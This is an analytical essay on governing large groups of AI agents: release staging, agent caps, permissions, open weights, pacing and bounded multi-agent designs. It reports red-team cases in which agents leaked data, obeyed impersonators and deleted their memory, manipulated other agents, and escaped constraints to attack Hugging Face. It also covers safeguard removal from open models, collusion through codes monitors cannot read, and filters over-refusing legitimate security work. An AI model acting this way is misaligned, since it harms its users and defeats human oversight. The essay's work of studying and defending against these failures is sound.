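In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at hacking. These organisations were to use it to secure their own software as part of Project Glasswing. The reasoning is that a model that finds security flaws helps whoever gets it first, so defenders should get it before attackers do.

Two months later Anthropic widened access. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that the company released one underlying model as two products. Anyone could use Fable 5, but a weaker model answered most questions about hacking, chemistry and biology. Anthropic removed some of those safeguards from Mythos 5 and offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

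By November, organisations could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Other business customers could use this very capable model only inside a product that scans code for flaws. Anthropic had also made its filters more precise. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and the company says its safeguards are just as robust.

The head start was useful but temporary. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic's customers that each generation of Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding them. Even if defenders have fixed everything one model can find, both they and attackers have to start again when the next model arrives.

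Anthropic's release stages depend on who the customer is and what they ask about. Accounts of them mention no stage based on the number of agents, so the staging they describe leaves a gap for multi-agent systems. Fable 5.2, the publicly available version, ran the operating-system project. Business Today adds that 1,000 Fable agents put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Anthropic's earlier project, with dozens of agents, took 11 days, nearly nine times as long. Much of the gain may come from a better model, but anyone worried about the speed of large groups would want a say in both the model and the number of agents.

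A provider could stage a release by size, letting everyone run teams of ten agents, then a hundred, then a thousand. After each step, it would check for price-fixing, agents that ignore stop orders, and work nobody asked for. This might also be cheaper than delaying a model. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its broad release, before rivals catch up, so every week of delay hurts them. If most customers run only a few agents, temporarily capping team size would put much less of the income from those months at risk.

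### Limits on number and permissions

A cap on the number of agents, whether temporary or permanent, is easy to enforce on a service that hosts the whole group. It is harder to enforce when a provider only answers requests, because the provider may not know which agents can reach one another, and a customer can spread a group over several accounts or providers. The number of agents is also a crude measure of risk, since twenty agents that share a stolen password may be more dangerous than a thousand that each summarise a separate document.

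Permissions limit what each agent can do, such as which files it can change or whether it can send email. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents with very few of these limits. They built six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messaging services and a long-term memory. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), people can run OpenClaw on their own devices and add skills written by other users. This means no company can recall it.

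Four of the six agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, where it could run any command and rewrite its own operating instructions. The agents communicated with people and one another by email and on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

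Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in detail. Seven mainly involved one agent and the people around it. One agent refused a researcher's request for a Social Security number, then handed over the full text of the email that contained it. In another case, a researcher changed their display name to that of the agent's owner. The agent detected the impersonation in the channel where it had already talked with the researcher, because the researcher's account number had not changed. In a new private channel, it accepted the false name, deleted its own memory files and gave the researcher administrator access.

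Other failures could spread between agents. One researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, the agent tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also sent the link to another agent without being told to, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too.

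Two agents instructed to reply to each other continued for at least nine days and designed a coordination protocol along the way. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, which would cost less than $3 even at Fable 5.2's output price, but nothing in the instructions would have ended it.

Contact between agents sometimes made them safer. When a researcher asked both Claude agents to move a file, one complied. The other refused and warned its partner that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and the two agreed on a stricter rule. A researcher posing as their owner also emailed the same pair, claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. The agents were right to reject the claim, but they had checked it by asking that same account, and each treated the other's agreement as further confirmation.

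The study shows that these failures can happen, but gives no rates. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not record every attack that failed. People started most of the agents' actions, and OpenClaw's scheduling features often did not work. We can also learn little about a group of hundreds from six agents in two separate chats.

The evidence about permissions is stronger because it does not depend on how often an attack succeeds. An agent without permission to change its own memory files cannot delete them, however convincing an impostor is. Shapira and colleagues argue that a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from other text, and that better engineering may not fix this. Permission limits work even when someone has fooled the model, but they also make agents less useful, and with software like OpenClaw the owner sets them. By default, an OpenClaw agent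 on a personal computer can reach all the files and passwords there, so safer defaults might prevent more harm than further instructions to the model.

The study also showed incidentally that a provider can control the output of a model it hosts, even one with open weights. The Kimi agents used Moonshot's own service, which repeatedly cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, and reported an "unknown error". A provider could interrupt an attack in the same way. But attackers can avoid this control by downloading the weights and running the model themselves, as can users who object to it.

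### Refusing to build some systems

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build agents at the highest of five levels of autonomy. All four authors work at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked 17 months later. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between set paths. At the third, it chooses which tools to use and how, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, and people no longer control what it can do.

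They compare benefits and risks for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. More autonomy can make an agent more helpful but also raises the risks to safety, security and privacy. They find no clear benefit from the last step to full autonomy. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

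Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help scientists understand human intelligence, or that a fully autonomous AGI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control even over an AGI. Their response is partly persuasive, because a system can design a better battery without being able to override its operators.

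It is harder to say which systems the rule forbids. The table of levels puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, and coding agents now do this routinely. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues restrict the term to agents that do so "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, the answer depends on whether the constraints hold, and the July agents escaped theirs.

Groups of agents, which Mitchell and colleagues mention only briefly, make the line even harder to draw. An agent allowed to write code and another allowed to run it could together do what neither is allowed to do alone. A narrower refusal might be easier to apply. A developer could decline to build groups that can buy their own computing power or start new copies of themselves without approval, because agents trying to escape human control would need to do both.

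### Slowing development itself

Restraint in release would not have prevented the July attack, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. A week after OpenAI disclosed its role, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the statement asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is among the 1,324 signatories that Willison mentions.

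The statement does not ask for a slowdown now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, considers this one of its main strengths, because people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree to prepare.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies might want a government's help. They might all prefer a slower pace, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress, said after the attack that the industry might have to pace development so that society has time to adapt.

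Critics called the signatories naive about China and accused them of seeking rules that would protect their own companies. They also asked why an industry needs Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists these objections and treats them all as having merit. The prisoner's dilemma is only a partial answer to the last one. A company that gave up all its research might hand the lead to a rival, but it can tolerate pausing particular work, as OpenAI did after July.

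On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may surpass human ability, and be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model has a perplexity of 8 if the typical probability it gives to the actual next word is one in eight. A better model has a lower perplexity.

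Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and rewarding a model for finishing tasks can make it a much better agent without improving its predictions.

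Another weakness of a limit based on perplexity is that it would treat a single agent and OpenAI's mathematics team alike, because ten thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one. To cover groups, a limit would also have to count the computing power a project uses to run its agents, which providers already measure to bill their customers.

Companies could avoid gaming by relying on many tests and expert judgement instead of one number, but that would make the result harder for outsiders to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's existing thresholds already have this problem. He thinks the company usually decides well, and he agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the higher threshold for biological risk, but Anthropic never said what test score would have crossed it.

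### Laws and official guidance

The main laws on advanced AI focus on individual models much more than on groups of agents. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. One of its explanatory passages mentions models that copy themselves, but the Act sets no threshold for the number of agents running at once. If a company goes from ten agents to ten thousand without retraining the model, that doesn't change whether the model exceeds the training threshold.

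A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Officials could use that time to test models together as well as individually. Outsiders cannot tell whether they do, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

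Australia's August 2026 report, by Reid and colleagues, deals with groups directly. It sorts them by who has authority over the agents:

- singular governance: one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop the whole system;
- federated governance: several organisations run agents in a shared environment under rules they have agreed;
- open environments: agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

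A hospital with its own team of agents can appoint a safety lead. Hospitals and insurers whose agents negotiate with one another need a contract specifying who may stop a transaction. On the open internet, a hospital can protect its own agents but must rely on others for safeguards like a standard way to verify who an unknown agent works for. Reid and colleagues identify who is in a position to act on each risk and which risks nobody is in a position to act on.

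The report is non-binding guidance and makes no policy recommendations. It does not directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents, which leaves out much of what people do with OpenClaw. The US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agents in February 2026 that may provide some of the missing infrastructure. Shapira and colleagues note that the initiative's priorities include agents' identity and authorisation, two areas where their researchers exploited weaknesses.

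Differences between countries limit all of these rules. A government can order a provider on its territory to cut off a hosted model, as the United States did in June, but it cannot recall weights that a company has published elsewhere. Companies could also move development to wherever the rules are loosest. Moving is difficult for the largest projects, because thousands of agents working at once need a lot of computing power, and a government can regulate the data centres within its borders. A few agents running on downloaded weights need only a few machines, which could be anywhere.

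## The case for open and fast progress

Restraint can also do harm. It can delay cures as well as dangers, shut out people who would have found faults, and let less careful developers catch up. People who favour open or fast development think these harms often outweigh the risks that restraint removes. Most of them write about AI in general, so readers have to work out what their arguments imply for large groups of agents.

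### The benefits that delay gives up

Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who spent years warning that AI could destroy humanity, makes a case against waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have risky surgery. The surgery may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will eventually do so. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than people might find cures for most causes of death, including old age.

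Bostrom starts with a simple comparison. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If such an AI let everyone stay as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Suppose launching it has a probability x of killing everyone. Launching still raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

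The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so someone can accept it and still prefer to launch next year. About 62 million people, or 0.8% of the world's population, die each year. A one-year delay would therefore save as many lives as it loses if it lowered the risk of disaster by about 0.8 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller if the launch is likely to fail anyway, because a failed launch saves nobody. Bostrom's more detailed models use a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year for everyone, about three times the actual rate. That is reasonable as an average over a lifetime, but it exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay.

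A company deciding about a single product faces the same kind of choice. Delay pays if

reduction in risk × loss > benefits lost by waiting

Suppose a company could release a service that runs teams of a thousand agents, and that releasing it six months earlier would save 20,000 lives through faster medical research. Suppose also that the worst catastrophe these teams could contribute to would kill 100 million people. If six months of testing lowered the chance of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, waiting would save 100,000 lives on average, and the company should wait. If testing lowered the chance by only 0.01 points, waiting would save 10,000 lives, and the company should release the service now.

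People who doubt that groups of agents could cause a catastrophe will favour the second set of numbers. But even people who think the danger is great should oppose a delay that doesn't reduce it, such as six months without any testing.

A cautious developer can also reduce the harm from waiting. If teams of 50 agents could do 80% of the medical research, capping teams at 50 for six months would lead to 4,000 deaths, compared with 20,000 from a full delay. If the cap reduced the risk as much as a full delay, it would be worthwhile even with the smaller reduction of 0.01 points.

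In Bostrom's own models, some delay is often best. The longest waits make sense when safety research is fairly slow but still useful, because very fast research needs only a short wait and very slow research gains little from one. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built the system, when researchers can study it directly. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

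The July incident is a problem for this plan because the danger arose before deployment. Pausing at that stage helps only if the developer can contain the agents while studying them.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. It could come too early, leaving people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, or it could push work into the military, where fewer outsiders can see it. Chip production could also continue, so that AI advances in one dangerous jump when the pause ends. This last concern is particularly relevant to large groups of agents, because developers could run nearly 12 times as many copies of the same model after a two-year pause if capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI expects. A pause on training new models would therefore need to come with a limit on how many agents one project can run.

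In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom acknowledges his earlier finding that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile for their sake. Haggstrom also doubts that many people would accept a large risk of dying soon for a chance to live a thousand years. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes that risk. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one respondent accepts that concern for existing people is only part of a plausible ethical view, but defends working out what that part implies.

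The benefits lost through delay are a strong reason not to halt AI development for decades, especially for people who are old or ill now, but a much weaker reason to oppose a few months of testing or a temporary cap on the size of AI teams.

### Defenders need the same tools

Attackers already use AI, so the people who protect computer systems need models at least as good as theirs to detect attacks and rehearse responses. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with 24 other signatories including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, gives this as a reason not to prohibit open weights. The signatories also argue that many teams with the same model will find more flaws than a few, though they concede that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

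During the July attack on Hugging Face, the company's staff first sent records of the break-in to leading hosted models. The providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, while the attackers faced no such filters. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on the company's own machines. It analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and the passwords in those records never left the company.

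Hugging Face adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could approve security teams in advance and relax its filters for them. That would not help a team that has to keep its data in-house, so open models are useful here. But GLM-5.2 was already available, and reading an attacker's records probably takes less skill than planning the attack. The case is therefore a good reason to leave such models available, but a weaker one for publishing every new model.

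The flaws researchers found in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, are a better test of whether defenders need the most capable models. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, had known about an underlying weakness since 2024 but had not worked out how attackers could use it or how to fix it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that researchers from the security firm Calif began examining PHP with GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July and could exploit the weakness within two weeks. The repair took two months because it required major changes to PHP's core.

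The Foundation planned to release the fixes on 22 October, but word leaked first. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the Foundation's account. On 20 October people began sharing the flaws' reference numbers online, and the Foundation brought the release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of a working attack. The next morning the software company Chainguard released its repaired version more than six hours early, so attackers could study the repair before other users could install it.

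The damage was smaller than many people expected. About three weeks later, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). One possible reason is that every website needs its own version of the attack, and criminals may not have had a model that could produce one. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the security firm Hacktron gave five models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to a particular website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. All three open-weight models failed, including one that had more than 20 hours. Hacktron also suggests a simpler explanation, that stolen data is hard to sell.

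The PHP case supports fast progress more than openness. The researchers needed a very capable model, although Tom's Hardware notes that the flaws might have stayed harmless if nobody had used AI to exploit them. But the researchers used a hosted model in a programme for vetted users, and secrecy gave the Foundation time to work on a fix. If OpenAI had published the model's weights in July, attackers could have run the same search during those two months. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* points out that the security industry has spent 25 years building a process for withholding details until a fix is ready.

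OpenAI's argument for speed depends on a similar delay. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the world is in a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI before the ability to attack with it becomes widely available. That is a reason to give defenders new models quickly, but also to avoid publishing the weights at the same time.

Companies still have to decide who counts as a defender. In April, OpenAI argued against limiting these tools to a small group of approved partners, while Anthropic preferred tighter control, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers think the limits on even OpenAI's broader programme put them at a disadvantage against attackers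 who use open-weight models without safeguards.

Flaws also have to be repaired once they are found, and OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* acknowledges that the number of flaws now overwhelms defenders. Agents can help with repairs too. In one OpenAI project, they prepared repairs for 948 potential flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, for $1.2 million, or about $1,300 each. But people then have to install the repairs. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and that nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions no longer officially supported. A more capable model would help attackers exploit those old versions at least as much as it would help their owners.

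### Outside scrutiny and control by a few companies

With open weights, outsiders can study a model in ways that a hosted service does not allow. They can examine its inner workings, retrain it, and later repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, says that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for research.

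Closed models can hinder research. METR could not test how much the agents in the July incident had influenced one another, because OpenAI had made the model inaccessible. Publishing the model would have made the test possible, but it would also have let anyone repeat the attack.

As a compromise, a company can let outside researchers run a model under supervision without giving them the weights, but this access depends on the continued cooperation of the company and sometimes of the government. Researchers who have downloaded the weights don't risk losing access if that cooperation ends. The Foresight Institute points out that researchers lost access to models overnight when the US government intervened over Anthropic's models in June.

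Supporters of openness often compare it with open-source software. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a16z, an investment firm that signed the open letter, repeats the saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". But the PHP weakness went unrepaired for two years even though anyone could read the code. Model weights are harder to inspect than code because they are billions of numbers, and nobody can find a harmful behavior just by reading them. Nor can anyone tell from the weights how a thousand copies will behave together. Researchers need to run the copies as a group to find out, and few universities have enough computing power to do so.

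The open letter also warns that a few closed models would become single points of failure and leave a few providers in control of critical technology. According to Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026), entrepreneurs and investors resisted proposals to ban Chinese models because they feared a ban would give Anthropic and OpenAI more power. a16z cites an estimate that switching from closed to open models would have cut average prices by over 70% in 2025 and saved customers $25 billion.

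This argument matters most for the danger that a few people could use many agents to seize power. If others can run capable agents too, they depend less on a company or ruler who might turn against them. But even when anyone can download a model, a company with its own data centres can run thousands of copies, while most people could not run even one copy of Kimi K3, which Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* describes as one of the largest open-weight models ever released. Open weights therefore do more to free customers from a single supplier than to protect a society from someone with far more computing power. Preventing a seizure of power would also require limits on who can control data centres and what they may do with them.

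### The marginal risk of open weights

Before agents were common, the debate about open weights centred on marginal risk, the harm people could do with a published model beyond what they could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing software. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that research was too limited to measure this risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

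Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success with existing tools and a 3% chance with a newly published model. The model's marginal risk is one percentage point, so blaming it for the full 3% would exaggerate its effect. But each published model then becomes one of the existing tools. If ten releases each add one point, the chance of success rises from 2% to 12%, even though each release looks fairly harmless compared with the one before.

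Agents make the comparison harder because they can do some of an attacker's work, while early chatbots could mainly provide information. Someone who has the weights can also run many agents privately, so no provider can notice that a hundred ordinary-looking requests belong to the same attack. Safeguards inside the model offer little protection. Forkast reports that in a May 2026 investigation, a free tool removed them from major open-weight models in minutes. This supports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that open models are harder to keep safe.

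All three open models that Hacktron tried failed its test, which suggests that they would have added little to the danger from the PHP flaws. But a single task is weak evidence, and Hacktron says that open models are good at many other security tasks. Sasha Baker, who leads OpenAI's work on national security policy, warns that attackers can do real harm without the most advanced models.

The most useful figure for the cautious view would be the marginal risk when someone runs many copies of a model. A tester could estimate this by comparing what a group of 100 agents achieves with the new weights and with the best weights already available.

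### Competition with less careful developers

Another worry is that if careful developers hold back, careless ones will take the lead. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, made this argument after the Hugging Face attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he saw no reason to stop American models from doing tasks that Chinese models do without difficulty. His example was the Chinese model Kimi K3, which a developer said had fixed 15 serious security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. Other supporters of AI disagreed with Sacks about restricting access. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes a public split over whether national security concerns should outweigh the need to stay ahead of China.

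How long a developer can pause without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but the gap varies by task. Kimi K3 briefly outranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July, according to Webull, yet a later version of K3 failed Hacktron's test. If the lead is six months and open developers keep up their pace, a closed company that pauses for three months will still be three months ahead, but one that pauses for a year will be six months behind. Other closed companies may be much closer behind, so a company that pauses alone may have less time.

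The followers' pace may also depend on the leaders. US officials allege that Chinese developers have trained their models on the outputs of American models. If that is true, a pause by the leaders would also slow the followers, because they would have no better model to copy. Their own research would continue, so the gap would still shrink, but more slowly than the simple calculation suggests.

The argument also assumes that the leading developers are the careful ones. OpenAI was among the leaders in July, and its agents carried out the attack. Proper supervision of that test would have prevented the attack, whatever OpenAI's competitors did. Some precautions are worth taking even if competitors don't take them, especially those that stop a developer's own agents from causing an accident. Competition is a stronger objection to precautions that work only if every developer adopts them, such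 as withholding a dangerous ability from attackers.

OpenAI proposes that the leading companies act jointly in those cases, with support from governments, which would change incentives and help monitor compliance. Bostrom warns that some parties to such an agreement might cheat, or that countries might accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict. Even with an agreement, no one could monitor every copy of a published model.

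Many supporters of American open models worry about a different race, over whose open models the world will use. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that if the United States restricts its open models, developers and governments elsewhere will build on Chinese ones. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) similarly contrasts American controls with China's use of open AI to spread its technology. These are good reasons to care about influence and trade, but they do not show that publishing a dangerous model is safe. Publishing an American model adds little danger if a public Chinese model already has the same harmful ability, but if the American model would be the first with that ability, publishing it creates the danger that advocates of caution want to avoid.

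### Where openness and speed part ways

Many people support either openness or fast progress, but not both. Amodei, for example, opposes publishing the weights of powerful models but wants to keep advancing AI. Withholding weights does not slow Anthropic's research. Haggstrom criticises Amodei for describing a long list of dangers and then insisting that developers must continue.

OpenAI favours some openness and some limits on speed. It has released an open model and told Axios that advances in Chinese open models "are not an argument against openness". But it also wants national rules for powerful models and coordinated limits on the pace of development. Mitchell and colleagues, who oppose fully autonomous agents, work at Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models.

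Commercial interests explain some of these combinations. Sacks accuses the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors, and the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* says they should compete on quality instead. But Foundation Capital explains that most signatories of the open letter buy models or build on them, so they also benefit commercially when models are cheap and easy to replace. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, questions whether their support is genuine, though neither side's motives determine whether a particular release is safe.

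### Many limited systems instead of one powerful one

Some researchers think building powerful AI as a group of agents could be safer than building it as a single system. In 2019 Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University, proposed what he called comprehensive AI services. People would use many services, each with a bounded job such as translating a document or designing a machine part, instead of one general AI. Together the services could do everything a general AI could, but no single service would need broad abilities or long-term goals.

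Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues develop a similar idea in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* for agents that can plan and respond to incentives. They want designers to deliberately limit each agent's knowledge, tools, memory or computing budget, and to connect the agents through channels that people can inspect. The resulting system would do less per unit of computing power than a single general system, but they think the extra control is worth the lost efficiency.

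For example, if a single agent working as an office assistant can read private files, browse the web and send messages freely, a malicious web page can trick it into sending the files to an attacker. A designer could give these three powers to separate agents and check what passes between them. Hyland and colleagues apply the same principle more widely, by separating planning from execution and proposing actions from approving them.

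This protection fails if the agents collude. Drexler thought designers could prevent collusion, for example by training the systems differently and limiting what they know about one another. Hyland and colleagues rely more on monitoring. They assume that agents communicate only through channels that people can read, and accept that nobody has solved the problem of agents inventing codes that people cannot understand.

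Agents can also fail together without colluding. Hyland and colleagues stress that the benefit of using many agents depends on their mistakes being independent. They cite Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 independent agents has a 60% chance of judging an action correctly, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If the agents are copies that always give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many vote.

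The July agents met neither condition, since nearly all of them ran on one model and they talked through a channel nobody had planned. The incident therefore does not refute the case for bounded systems, but it shows that designers cannot assume agents will use only the channels they are given. Agents sharing an unmonitored channel could recombine the powers the designer had separated.

The agent that coordinates the others is a further difficulty, because if it can see all the information and command every tool, the designer has in effect rebuilt the single powerful system. Hyland and colleagues suggest limiting the coordinator too, or using several coordinators that check one another. This may work for routine jobs, but they acknowledge that scientific research and complex planning are harder to divide into bounded parts, and these are among the tasks for which people most want large teams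 of agents.

Advocates of caution have little reason to oppose a bounded system whose limits hold for the whole group. But a collection of narrow agents can be general-purpose and scalable if users can keep adding skills and copies. Bounded systems may also remain uncommon without deliberate effort. Hyland and colleagues observe that commercial incentives have favoured single products that serve many uses, and that today's groups of agents are developing around systems that nobody designed to be bounded.
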